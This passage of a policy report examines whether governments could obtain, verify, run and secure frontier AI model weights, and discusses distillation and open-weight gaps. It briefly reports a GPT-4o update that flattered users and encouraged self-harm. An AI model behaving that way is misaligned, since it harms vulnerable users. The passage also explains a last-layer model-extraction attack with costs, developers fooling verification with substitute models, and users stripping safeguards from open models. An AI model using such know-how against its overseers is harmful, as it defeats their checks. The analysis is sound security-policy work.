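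Local employees give a government less leverage. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so a British court could order its staff to produce a file and punish them if they refused. But staff can hand over only files they can access, and Google's American parent company, Alphabet, could cut off that access.

The parent company's location usually matters most because the parent controls the weights. Its home government can order it to produce a file it keeps abroad. The United States wrote this power into law for customers' communications in the CLOUD Act of 2018, after Microsoft refused to hand over emails from a server in Ireland. A foreign government may only be able to reach a local subsidiary, which can truthfully reply that it has no copy of the weights.

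The EU has partly closed this gap by requiring foreign developers of general-purpose models to appoint a representative in the EU. According to Oxford Law Blogs (2025), duties under the AI Act also depend on who really controls development, so a company can't easily escape them by splitting itself up.

A government can also threaten a company's sales. In August 2024 the social network X closed its office in Brazil during a dispute with the Supreme Court over blocking accounts. The court blocked X nationwide and took money from the accounts of Starlink, a satellite internet company that Elon Musk also controls. X complied, and the court restored its service in October. X had to pay some fines and block a few accounts, but an AI developer could lose much more by publishing its weights.

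Suppose that a developer has worldwide sales of €50 billion and earns profits of €1.5 billion a year in the EU, and that publication would cost it €10 billion. The AI Act's maximum fine for a developer of this size is 3% of worldwide sales:

€50 billion × 0.03 = €1.5 billion

If the developer refused to publish, paid the fine and left the EU, its losses would take more than five years to reach the €10 billion that publication would cost it. Confidential access with a 1% risk of an equally damaging leak would have an expected cost of €100 million. The developer would therefore probably accept an inspection but leave the market rather than publish.

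A developer's home government might forbid even an inspection. Washington's June order to Anthropic barred all foreign nationals from two models, which on its face would have included the Commission's evaluators. China's Data Security Law similarly bars companies from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement without official approval. A developer that received conflicting orders would probably obey the government with jurisdiction over its headquarters and most of its staff, and give up its customers elsewhere if it had to.

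## What lies between a legal order and a working copy?

A government with an enforceable order still has to obtain the weights, check that they are the right ones, run them and keep them safe. A cooperative developer can help with all of this. If the developer resists, officials could end up with drives they can't read.

### How developers guard the file

Developers protect their weights against thieves, but the same defences would get in the way of officials with a warrant.

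**Encryption** scrambles a stored file so that only someone with the right key can read it. Companies usually keep the keys on separate hardware, so the data on a seized drive would look random, and no known computer could guess the key. An order to the cloud company that owns the machines might not help either, because the developer may be the only one with the keys.

**Confidential computing** extends this protection to a model in use. An ordinary computer has to decrypt the weights to run them, so whoever controls the machine could copy them. A confidential-computing chip shields its memory even from the machine's owner. It also sends the key server proof of which software it is running, and the server releases the key only if that software is on an approved list. Officials who carried the machine away or changed its software would probably not get the key.

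**Limits on outgoing data** work because the weights file is huge and the model's answers are tiny. In May 2025 Anthropic announced that it had limited how fast data could leave the systems holding its weights. If a developer capped outgoing traffic at 10 megabits per second, a 1.4-terabyte file would take 13 days to transfer, giving security staff time to notice.

Few people at a careful developer can access the weights, and Anthropic requires a second person to approve access. Other developers have had looser controls. The speaker in *Security*, an undated talk from the research organisation FAR.AI, says that some weights are still on researchers' laptops, though he expects developers to confine them to data centres.

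If the company cooperates, its staff can decrypt the file and copy it onto drives. If it refuses, a government's best option is probably to go to court. Companies have no privilege against self-incrimination in the United States, so a court could fine a developer every day until it supplied the keys. The developer could delete the keys, which would make every encrypted copy useless within seconds. But it would lose its own product too, and the people responsible could go to prison for obstruction.

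### RAND's five security levels

The usual scale for these defences comes from Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, who wrote *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) for the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. They identified 38 distinct kinds of attack and estimated which attackers could carry out each one, according to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary from the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. They then defined five levels by the strongest attacker that a developer could probably stop:

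| Level | Attackers the defences should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional criminals looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by the most capable state agencies |
| SL5 | The same agencies when the theft is a top priority |

Developers tend to describe their security without claiming a level. OpenAI said in October 2026 that its programme was designed to protect against threats "from insider risks to cybercriminals to nation states", but this is an aim, not a test result. Anthropic said more specifically that its 2025 measures did not aim to stop either employees working for a foreign state or state programmes that specifically targeted the company, which puts them well short of SL5 on RAND's scale.

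Probably no one has reached SL5. The first draft of a detailed standard for it, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, appeared only in 2026, and the Washington think tank IFP has published a proposal for a national "sprint" to reach it. Better security would also make a hostile seizure harder. A developer that could keep out a foreign intelligence service could probably obstruct its own government's technicians, though it would still have to obey a court order.

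### Is it the right file?

Officials can't tell which model a file contains by looking at it. A reluctant developer could hand over last year's model, a version it had deliberately weakened, or a file with parts missing. Missing parts are the easiest to catch, because the model would fail to load or would produce nonsense, whereas an older model would work normally.

The best check uses a hash and has to be set up in advance. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short code, and changing a single bit of the file changes the code completely. If developers had to register the hash of every model they released, officials could calculate the hash of the file they received and compare the two. Bucknall and colleagues suggest a simpler system, in which each version of a model has an arbitrary ID that reveals nothing about its design. Officials would have to trust the developer to attach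 the ID to the right version, whereas anyone with the file can recalculate a hash. A matching hash proves that the developer delivered the file it registered, but not that customers were using that file.

Without a registered hash, officials could test their copy by putting the same questions to it and to the developer's live service. They would need many questions, because language models choose their words partly at random and two identical copies often give different answers. The probabilities that a model assigns to possible words are more informative. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that they reliably reveal even a minor update or a compressed set of weights, as long as the tester has a reference copy. But the developer can withhold the probabilities, or could detect the test questions and answer them with a different model. The paper concludes that no software method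 works reliably against a determined provider.

Researchers have since made progress with tests that need only the text of the answers. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) relies on models being bad at choosing at random. A model asked many times for a random number will favour some numbers, and the pattern differs from model to model, so a large set of one-word answers can identify the model.

*API-TAIL* (2026) measures how surprising a service's answers would be if they came from the model it claims to use. The paper uses 143,955 responses from commercial services, including 26 services that were honestly running one of two open-weight models. The test wrongly flagged an honest service at most 6.9% of the time. When a tenth of the answers came from a different model, the test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. Older methods, adjusted to tolerate the same range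 of honest settings, never detected it with 200 requests.

These are good results for a customer who suspects a cheap substitute, but a government would have a harder problem. The researchers could compare against published weights that they knew were genuine. Officials would be comparing a file they didn't trust with a service they couldn't inspect.

If the answers differed, the developer might have an innocent explanation. *API-TAIL* lists several ordinary settings that shift a model's answers, including randomness, repetition penalties and default system prompts. The live service might also send easy questions to a smaller model. *One Token Is Enough* cites an earlier audit in which a third of the services offering Meta's Llama models deviated from the published weights. A host can do this for ordinary reasons, such as compressing a model to save money.

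If the answers matched, officials would know that their copy behaves like today's service on the questions they asked. They wouldn't know whether the developer had a better model it hadn't released. They could also miss rare changes. Suppose that someone altered the copy to give bad answers to one question in 100,000, and that officials tested it with 10,000 random questions. The chance that they would see even one bad answer is:

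1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^10,000 ≈ 9.5%

Secure hardware would provide stronger evidence, since a confidential-computing chip can certify which weights a service is running. But the developer would have to install it beforehand, and outsiders would need to be able to check the software running on it. It would be easier for officials to watch the company's engineers copy the file from the servers that are answering customers. Deception is also risky, because lying to a US federal agency can carry five years in prison and several engineers would probably have to keep quiet.

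### What the weights lack

A genuine and complete set of weights still isn't a working product. The service that customers know has several other parts, some of which are easier to replace than others:

| Missing part | What it does | Could a government replace it? |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture code | Specifies the calculations that use the weights | Easily if the design is public; otherwise only by working backwards from the file |
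| Tokenizer | Turns text into the numbered fragments the model expects | Not easily; it needs the original |
| Inference software | Spreads the work over many chips and handles many users at once | Usually, from public packages, but an unusual design needs new code |
| Tools | Let the model search the web, run programs or open files | Yes, though the model may work less well with unfamiliar ones |
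| System instructions | Tell the model how to behave in the service | Yes, by writing new ones |
| Filters and monitoring | Block dangerous requests and flag suspicious users | In part, by building its own |

The tokenizer is a tiny file compared with the weights, but the model is useless without it. If the original tokenizer assigns the number 4,012 to "river" and a replacement assigns it to "tax", the model will process "tax" as "river" whenever a user types it.

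The copy might also perform worse than the service even with all six parts. Bucknall and colleagues point out that developers guard their sampling procedures, the methods they use to get better answers from a running model. A service might generate several answers to a hard question and pick the best. An agency that ran the same weights in the simplest way could underestimate what the model can do, a serious mistake in a safety test.

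The developer also could not monitor a government's private copy, so only the government could notice if an official misused it. Anthropic recently found and banned accounts that had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* explains that the company could do this partly because Claude runs on a system it oversees.

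A carefully written order would therefore list these parts as well as the weights. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill covers some of them by including the underlying code. But an order can't easily capture what the developer's staff know. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) describes this know-how as spread across code, documents, conversations and people's heads. Officials could run a model without most of that knowledge, but they would have trouble repairing it or building the next one.

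### How many chips would it take?

A model runs well only if all its weights fit in the memory of the specialised chips, called accelerators, that do the calculations. The minimum number for 1.4 terabytes, or 1,400 gigabytes, depends on the chip:

| Nvidia chip | Memory per chip | Calculation | Minimum number |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 80 GB | 1,400 ÷ 80 = 17.5 | 18 |
| B200 | 192 GB | 1,400 ÷ 192 = 7.3 | 8 |
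| B300 | 288 GB | 1,400 ÷ 288 = 4.9 | 5 |

These chips usually come in servers of eight. Eight B300s have about 2.3 terabytes of memory on paper, so loading the weights would leave roughly 0.9 terabytes. The model needs that space to keep track of each conversation in progress, and long documents use a lot of it. One server is therefore enough for a small team to test the model. Moonshot AI recommends at least 64 chips for Kimi K3, a model of this size, which makes more sense for a service with many users.

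A closed model could also need more memory than this. If its developer stored the same number of weights at 16 bits each instead of 4, the file would be 5.6 terabytes and the minimum would rise to 20 B300s.

The cost depends on rental prices, which vary a great deal. Suppose that a B300 costs $5 an hour. Then:

- 8 chips × $5 × 8,760 hours = about $350,000 a year
- 64 chips × $5 × 8,760 hours = about $2.8 million a year

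Ten engineers to run the larger system, at $400,000 each, would cost $4 million, which could be more than the cost of the chips. If the 64 chips together produced 50,000 fragments of text per second without idling, they would produce 180 million an hour for $320, or about $1.80 per million. If they were idle three-quarters of the time, the cost would rise to about $7.10 per million. An agency with its own isolated system couldn't fill quiet hours with customers from other time zones, as a commercial service can.

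These sums are small for a national government, at least for testing and modest internal use. Serving a whole country would cost far more. If that took a thousand systems of 64 chips, the chips alone would cost $2.8 billion a year.

Getting chips into a secure building may be harder than paying for them. In 2026, US intelligence agencies didn't have enough of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips to run current models from OpenAI and others, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic may keep supplying Claude to the NSA*, which cites the New York Times. Anthropic's Mythos could run on older chips and was supposedly the only short-term option for the National Security Agency's (NSA) classified networks, even though the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply chain risk. The White House approved $9 billion for new chips, but Congress still had to agree. If the richest intelligence agencies in the world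 had this problem with models that companies were willing to supply, a smaller country that seized a model could easily have nowhere to run it.

### Keeping the copy secret

Once a government has its own copy of the weights, thieves can steal them from a second place. The best-known leak of model weights came from sharing them outside the company. In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and offered the weights to researchers who applied for them. A week later the weights appeared on the web forum 4chan, according to The Verge's *Meta's powerful AI language model has leaked online*. Meta asked websites to remove the files, but copies kept circulating.

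The French developer Mistral had a similar leak in January 2024. Its chief executive confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked a compressed version of an older model. In both cases the developer had let outsiders hold the weights but hadn't asked them to protect the file as strictly as a military secret, so the risk at a well-run agency is probably lower than these leaks suggest.

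No theft of a closed frontier model's weights appears to have become public in 2025 or 2026, but there were several lapses and thefts of other kinds:

- In January 2026 a jury convicted a former Google engineer, Linwei Ding, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had taken more than 2,000 pages of confidential information while secretly working with Chinese companies, according to CBS News' *Former Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets for Chinese firms*. The documents described Google's chips and the software for its AI supercomputers, as ITPro's *Former Google engineer convicted of economic espionage* explains.
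- In March Anthropic exposed nearly 3,000 internal documents, some of which described an unreleased model. Its content system made uploaded files public by default, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms leaked model marks a "step change" in reasoning*.
- In October prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer over a recording device hidden in a conference room where executives briefed government officials. OpenAI said it had "no indications" that he had taken weights, source code or customer data, the Los Angeles Times' *Here's what we know about the man* (2026) reported. Constantin (2026), in *The charged OpenAI engineer had a one-way ticket out of the US*, notes that prosecutors haven't alleged that a foreign government directed him, and the law presumes him innocent.

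The lack of a known theft is only weak evidence that the weights are safe. A criminal might publish or sell a stolen model, but an intelligence service would use it quietly, and the developer might never find out. The cases show that insiders are a danger, and a government copy would add insiders whom the developer hadn't chosen.

Governments have also lost secrets at least as sensitive as model weights. In 2016 and 2017 a group called the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools that had apparently come from the NSA. Other attackers used one of them in the WannaCry attack of May 2017, which disrupted hospitals across England.

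The risk grows with the number of copies. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed in June, tells intelligence and defence agencies to set up joint exchanges for data and AI models that several separate secure networks can reach. Sharing saves each agency from having to obtain its own model, but it could put the weights in more places. Suppose that every site has a 1% chance of losing the file each year, independently of the others. Over three years, the chance of at least one theft is:

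- one site: 1 − 0.99³ ≈ 3%
- five sites: 1 − 0.99¹⁵ ≈ 14%

The 1% is only an illustration. Sites that share software and staff could also fail together, which would make the calculation less reliable.

### Keeping it up to date

After the handover, the developer continues to fix mistakes in its model and repair safeguards that users have learned to get around, and it eventually replaces the model. The government's copy stays the same unless someone updates it.

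The same memorandum directs agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system the armed forces depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. This protection delays significant updates, because officials must approve them first, and a developer that gave up its weights under protest might not provide updates.

Officials could fine-tune the copy themselves, for example on recent documents or military terminology. That would keep it useful for familiar tasks, but it wouldn't make it as capable as a new model the developer had trained with more computing power. To stay at the frontier, the government would have to obtain, check and install each new model as it came out.

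## Can weights be reconstructed without the owner?

A government that can't get the weights from the developer might try to rebuild the model from outside, through model extraction, distillation, or independently training an equally capable model. Only extraction would recover the developer's actual weights, although people describe all three as "copying the model". Distillation and independent training produce different weights that may perform similarly.

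### Recovering the actual weights

Researchers have recovered a small part of some commercial models. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues describe extracting the last layer of two OpenAI models using only the access available to paying customers. OpenAI gave them permission, and they deleted the data afterwards.

Their method exploits the shape of the last layer. A language model gives every possible next fragment of text a score, then turns the scores into probabilities. It may have 50,000 fragments to choose from, but it calculates all 50,000 scores from a much shorter list of numbers, perhaps 2,048, which the earlier layers produce. The length of the shorter list is the model's width. The last layer is a plain multiplication:

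scores = last-layer weights × internal numbers

A toy model shows how this gives the weights away. Suppose that the model has a width of one, that it chooses between three fragments, and that its last-layer weights are 1, 2 and 3. One prompt produces the internal number 2, and another produces 5:

- 2 × (1, 2, 3) = (2, 4, 6)
- 5 × (1, 2, 3) = (5, 10, 15)

Someone who saw only the scores would notice that they are always in the ratio 1:2:3. The scores must therefore all come from a single internal number, and the weights must be in the same ratio. But the weights could be either 1, 2 and 3 or 10, 20 and 30, because the larger weights would give the same scores if the internal numbers were a tenth as large.

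For a real model, an outsider has to collect score lists for thousands of prompts. If the width is 2,048, every new list after 2,048 sufficiently different ones is a combination of earlier lists. Carlini and colleagues checked this on Pythia 1.4B, an open-weight model, and the number of lists that weren't combinations of earlier ones stopped rising at the model's true width. The same lists also reveal the last-layer weights, with an ambiguity like the one in the toy example.

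Commercial services didn't show complete score lists. But OpenAI let users see the probabilities of the likeliest fragments and raise or lower the scores of fragments they chose, and the researchers combined these features to infer the rest. They reported the following costs:

| OpenAI model | Finding the width | Recovering the last layer |
|---|---|---|
| ada | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
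| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

The last three layer extraction costs are estimates because the researchers chose not to extract those layers, to protect the weights. OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct.

The last layer is a small part of a large model. Meta's LLaMA 65B, for example, has a width of 8,192 and a vocabulary of 32,000 fragments:

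8,192 × 32,000 = about 262 million weights, or 0.4% of 65 billion

Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend their attack beyond the last layer. That layer only multiplies its inputs by weights, so an outsider can work backwards through it. The earlier layers also contain nonlinear operations, which can't be undone in the same way. Researchers had previously extracted whole networks, but only small and simple ones. Some of those attacks make tiny changes to a network's input and measure how the output changes. This doesn't work on a language model because its input is made of discrete pieces of text, which can't be changed by tiny amounts.

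OpenAI and Google changed their services to block the attack or make it more expensive. One simple defence is to stop customers from adjusting scores and seeing probabilities in the same request, which makes the attack about ten times as expensive. The researchers could still recover the scores without seeing any probabilities, as long as they could adjust the scores, but they needed many more requests. They doubted that developers could hide this information completely in the long run.

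*Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (2024) reports that by November 2024 researchers had also recovered the settings that control how a model picks its words, and prompts used in fine-tuning. The paper itself studies model stealing in theory, for much simpler models of text. Others may have gone further since, but these results are very far from a complete frontier model, and Carlini and colleagues said they didn't expect to steal an entire commercial model bit for bit.

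A government might find the method more useful for checking weights that a developer has handed over than for reconstructing them. If the developer also gave officials the necessary access to its live service, they could test whether the last layer of those weights matched the one the service uses. A mismatch would be hard for the developer to explain, though a match wouldn't prove that the other layers were the same.

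### Imitating the model

Distillation doesn't require any knowledge of the original weights. It usually works like this:

1. The distiller decides what its own model, the student, should learn, and prepares many prompts on that subject.
2. It sends the prompts to a stronger model, the teacher, and saves the answers, preferably with the reasoning behind them.
3. It throws out answers that are wrong or badly written.
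4. It trains the student to predict each saved answer from its prompt, one fragment at a time, as in ordinary training.

The teacher can also grade the student's own attempts, so that the student learns by trial and error. Engineers call this reinforcement learning.

In the original distillation technique, from 2015, a student model learned to match all of the teacher model's probabilities. Commercial services often return only the text. In the Interconnects newsletter post *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, the researcher Nathan Lambert therefore prefers to describe the current practice as training on synthetic data. Developers openly distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model without permission.

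### The 2026 allegations

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the companies allegedly went through resellers who ran large networks of accounts. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillers' prompts with ordinary customers' requests. The distillers' prompts focused on programming, reasoning and using software tools. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek also used Claude to grade answers and to write inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions, and MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to a new Claude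 model within 24 hours of its release.

Anthropic says it identified the companies with "high confidence" from internet addresses, account data and, in some cases, information from other firms. Outsiders can't easily check this, because most of the evidence is in Anthropic's records. But OpenAI had made a similar complaint about DeepSeek in a letter to a congressional committee on 12 February, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*.

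ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that by September, Anthropic had attributed 151 million exchanges to a single operation by Alibaba, more than nine times the February total for all three companies. Some companies allegedly bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude or secretly passed their own customers' requests to it.

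The US government sided with Anthropic the same month. A joint warning from the NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), names six companies. It claims that distillation is the core of their strategy, "not merely a supplement", and that the Chinese government probably knows about it.

DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not replied to Fox News when it published the February allegations (*Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*). China's government later rejected the American claims and threatened countermeasures if Washington used them to hold back Chinese AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). A 2026 commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai describes the American position as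 an attempt to keep access to frontier AI aligned with American interests.

Western critics call the American developers hypocritical for complaining about copying, since they trained their own models on other people's work without asking. *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), by the London law firm Mishcon de Reya, calls the developers' complaint hard to understand for the same reason. American companies also learn from Chinese models. Tom's Hardware cites a report that the American company Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its Inkling model. These are fair points about who is entitled to complain, but they don't cast doubt on whether the copying happened.

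### How much ability does distillation transfer?

Anthropic can't say precisely how much the Chinese models gained. Its head of threat intelligence told Fox News only that the gains were "meaningful" and "substantial". In July its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on Anthropic's website that distillation can bring Chinese models within a few months of American ones but doesn't make them equal.

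The most careful independent estimate is in *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Epoch AI concludes that distillation might let a developer match a broad range of abilities with several times less computing power, though probably not ten times less. It calls the evidence patchy. For example, Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training text, but distillation was only part of the method used to train it.

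DeepSeek distilled its R1 model into several versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, using about 4 billion tokens, or fragments of text. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, R1 scored 71.5%. The student with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1%, and the one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. The students did much better on school-level mathematics, where even the smallest scored 83.9% against R1's 97.3%. A distiller that tests only a few favourable subjects could therefore easily overestimate how much it has copied.

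Epoch AI gives further reasons for caution. A student model may do well on popular tests without becoming as capable in general. Strong reasoning tends to require large-scale reinforcement learning, which the distiller has to run itself. A developer can also keep its best model in-house or sell it only to selected customers, so distillers never see its answers.

Lambert writes in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that the best open-weight models are now good enough to serve as teachers, so a strong new model is no longer evidence that its developer copied Claude or GPT. The newsletter Interconnected argues that some Chinese companies don't need distillation at all. It predicts that losing access to American models would set the smaller independent companies back temporarily and matter less to large ones with plenty of their own data.

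The estimates are therefore hard to reconcile with the claim that distillation is the core of Chinese AI development. Distillation is a large advantage if it reduces the computing power needed several-fold, but a company would still need a capable model to start from and thousands of chips to train it.

### Why a distilled model is a different file

The amount of text that distillers collect is small compared with the size of a frontier model. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax could have obtained 100 billion tokens from Claude, based on at least 10 million exchanges of about 10,000 tokens each. The size of Claude is secret, but Kimi K3, with its 2.8 trillion parameters, can stand in for it:

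- MiniMax: 100 billion tokens ÷ 2.8 trillion parameters = about 0.04 tokens per parameter
- Alibaba: 151 million exchanges × 10,000 tokens = about 1.5 trillion tokens, or 0.5 per parameter

Solving for unknowns generally requires at least as many independent measurements as there are unknowns. Even the Alibaba operation would have collected only about one token for every two unknowns. A token is also a poor measurement, because it shows which fragment of text the model produced but not the exact probabilities used to select it. The true token counts could also be much smaller, because the figure of 10,000 tokens per exchange is a guess.

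More text wouldn't solve the problem, because many different sets of weights produce the same answers, so even a perfect imitation could have completely different weights. In the toy model above, weights of 1, 2 and 3 behaved exactly like weights of 10, 20 and 30. In a large network, an engineer can also reorder the units in a layer, along with their connections, without changing any answers.

In practice, distillers don't try to recover the teacher's weights. The Qwen models that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers kept Qwen's design, so their weights were adjusted versions of Alibaba's, not R1's. A government that distilled Claude would likewise end up with its own model, which it could inspect, run and publish. But it would learn little about Claude's internals, and could miss a flaw that never showed up in the answers it collected.

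Distillation would also change the developer's legal complaint. Mishcon de Reya considers breach of contract the strongest claim against a distiller in most cases, because copyright and trade secret law don't fit well. But a contract binds only those who agreed to it, so a government that bought transcripts from someone else might not be in breach. If it published the distilled model, the developer would probably have a weaker case that this was a taking, because the government wouldn't be releasing the developer's secret weights.

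### Training an equal model independently

A government could avoid the developer altogether and pay for its own model. The cost depends mainly on how much computing power the training takes. Epoch AI publishes estimates for several models from 2025 and early 2026. To turn them into money, suppose that a B300 chip performs 10¹⁵ useful calculations per second, costs $5 an hour to rent, and trains the model for 90 days:

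| Model | Estimated calculations | Chips needed | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 (January 2026) | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | About 750 | $8 million |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | About 8,500 | $92 million |
| Grok 4 (July 2025) | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | About 64,000 | $694 million |

Epoch AI labels its figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 as speculative. It gives no figures for newer closed models such as GPT-5.5, which may have needed more.

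These costs cover only the final training run. Epoch AI finds that developers use most of their computing power on experiments to work out how to set up that run. If the final run took a fifth of the total, developing a model like GPT-5 would cost about $460 million in computing power, and one like Grok 4 about $3.5 billion. Many governments could afford that, but some, particularly those subject to American export controls, could not get the chips.

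More computing power doesn't guarantee a better model. Grok 4 apparently used more than seven times as much computing power as GPT-5 but scored 147 on Epoch AI's capabilities index, against 150 for GPT-5. Kimi K2.5 scored 148 six months later with about a ninetieth of Grok 4's computing power. Some of that gain in efficiency may have come from distillation, but much of the rest came from know-how about data, model design and training methods.

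A state programme would have to hire people with this knowledge. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about $350,000 a year, so 500 of them would cost $175 million a year. A large country could afford this, but civil service pay scales may not allow such salaries, and the most experienced researchers cost far more.

Know-how does spread. Academics came fairly close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release and before DeepMind had published the details. OpenAI introduced the first reasoning model, and several competitors followed within months. But Epoch AI doubts that imitation can make up for having a tenth of the computing power. Even a team that understood a new method immediately would need perhaps three months to train its own model, while the leading companies kept improving theirs.

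Like many state-backed projects, a government can build on somebody else's open-weight model instead of starting from nothing. This is usually the cheapest way to get a capable model, and the quality of the result depends on how far the best open-weight models are behind proprietary ones.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

Epoch AI and two government bodies have measured the gap. The UK's AI Security Institute published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* in July 2026. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested one of the same models in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Epoch AI gives a newer figure in *Open-weight models*, a list of its findings.

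| Measured by | Abilities and models | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General; best open-weight models since January | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General; GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Hacking; GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking; GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking; GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

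Epoch AI's estimate that open-weight models lag closed models by four months uses a rule that is generous to open-weight models. For each day, Epoch finds the most recent date when the leading closed model was not clearly better than that day's best open-weight model, allowing for uncertainty in the scores. If the open-weight model has to score higher outright, the lag rises to six months.

Even that estimate may be too low, because closed developers don't always release their best models and open-weight models tend to do worse on tests whose questions are private. In CAISI's results, the open-weight GLM-5.2 scored 75.3% on a public programming test and GPT-5.5 scored 81.0%. On a private programming test that CAISI wrote, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and GPT-5.5 scored 78.0%.

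AISI tested the models' hacking skills on 70 short tasks. GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one released five months earlier. AISI also had the models attack simulated computer networks. One attack had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse on that network than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the best closed models at hacking even when it came out. DeepSeek's lag on this test was therefore more than seven months, so the range of 4 to 7 months understates it. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks, and the networks had no active defenders. However, AISI made no special effort to improve the open-weight models' performance, so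 they may be slightly more capable than they appeared.

AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, so open-weight models seemed to be catching up. Epoch AI's October figure is less favourable to them, though the two organisations use different tests, so their numbers aren't directly comparable. The July figures also compare open-weight models with closed ones from before April 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made unusually large advances in hacking. AISI warns that its results don't predict whether open-weight models will match those advances as quickly.

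Kimi K3's arrival in July set off another argument about how far Chinese models trail American ones. In May, Amodei had put China 6 to 12 months behind in the most dangerous hacking abilities. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) contrasts this with K3's arrival ten weeks later as a rival to the best American models on key tests. But scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026) notes that K3 beat Claude Fable 5 on only 12 of the 35 tests that Moonshot itself published. Most tests of general ability are also poor measures of hacking ability, and Epoch AI's October figure for hacking is still within Amodei's range.

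There is better evidence that open-weight models have become useful. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 can do many of the programming tasks behind Anthropic's rapid growth, whereas hardly anyone used DeepSeek's R1 for valuable work.

A short lag between the best models and open-weight ones weakens the case for a state programme. Suppose a government needs 18 months to assemble a team and train a model as good as today's best. If open-weight models reach that level in 4 to 7 months, the government will finish about a year after it could have downloaded an equally good model for free. The programme would make more sense as insurance, in case China restricts exports of new weights or developers stop publishing their best models.

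## What would publication do to safety and security?

Publishing a frontier model's weights would permanently remove most of the tools its developer uses to prevent misuse. It is less clear how much harm would follow. That depends on what people could do with the model that they can't already do with others, and on how much time defenders have to prepare. Publication would also benefit security and research, partly because the developer would no longer control how the model is used.

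### What the developer could no longer do

A developer that runs its model as a service can watch for abuse, block particular users, and fix or withdraw the model, but it cannot do any of this with copies that other people hold.

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released later that year and that had more than 3 million downloads a month. If gpt-oss-120b had a similar fault, OpenAI could publish a corrected version, but it couldn't make anyone install it or delete the old one.

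The developer would also lose its records of what people do with the model. After a cyberattack, a company that hosts a model can search its logs for the account responsible. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that the developer cannot detect or trace abuse after publication. Their warning is somewhat more credible because several of them work for Z.ai, a Chinese company that publishes the weights of its GLM models.

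Publication would give every kind of user the model at once, from curious amateurs to intelligence services. Amateurs wouldn't need the skill to remove its safeguards, because someone else could do so and post the modified model. Casper and colleagues report that people have already modified thousands of open-weight language models to disable their safeguards.

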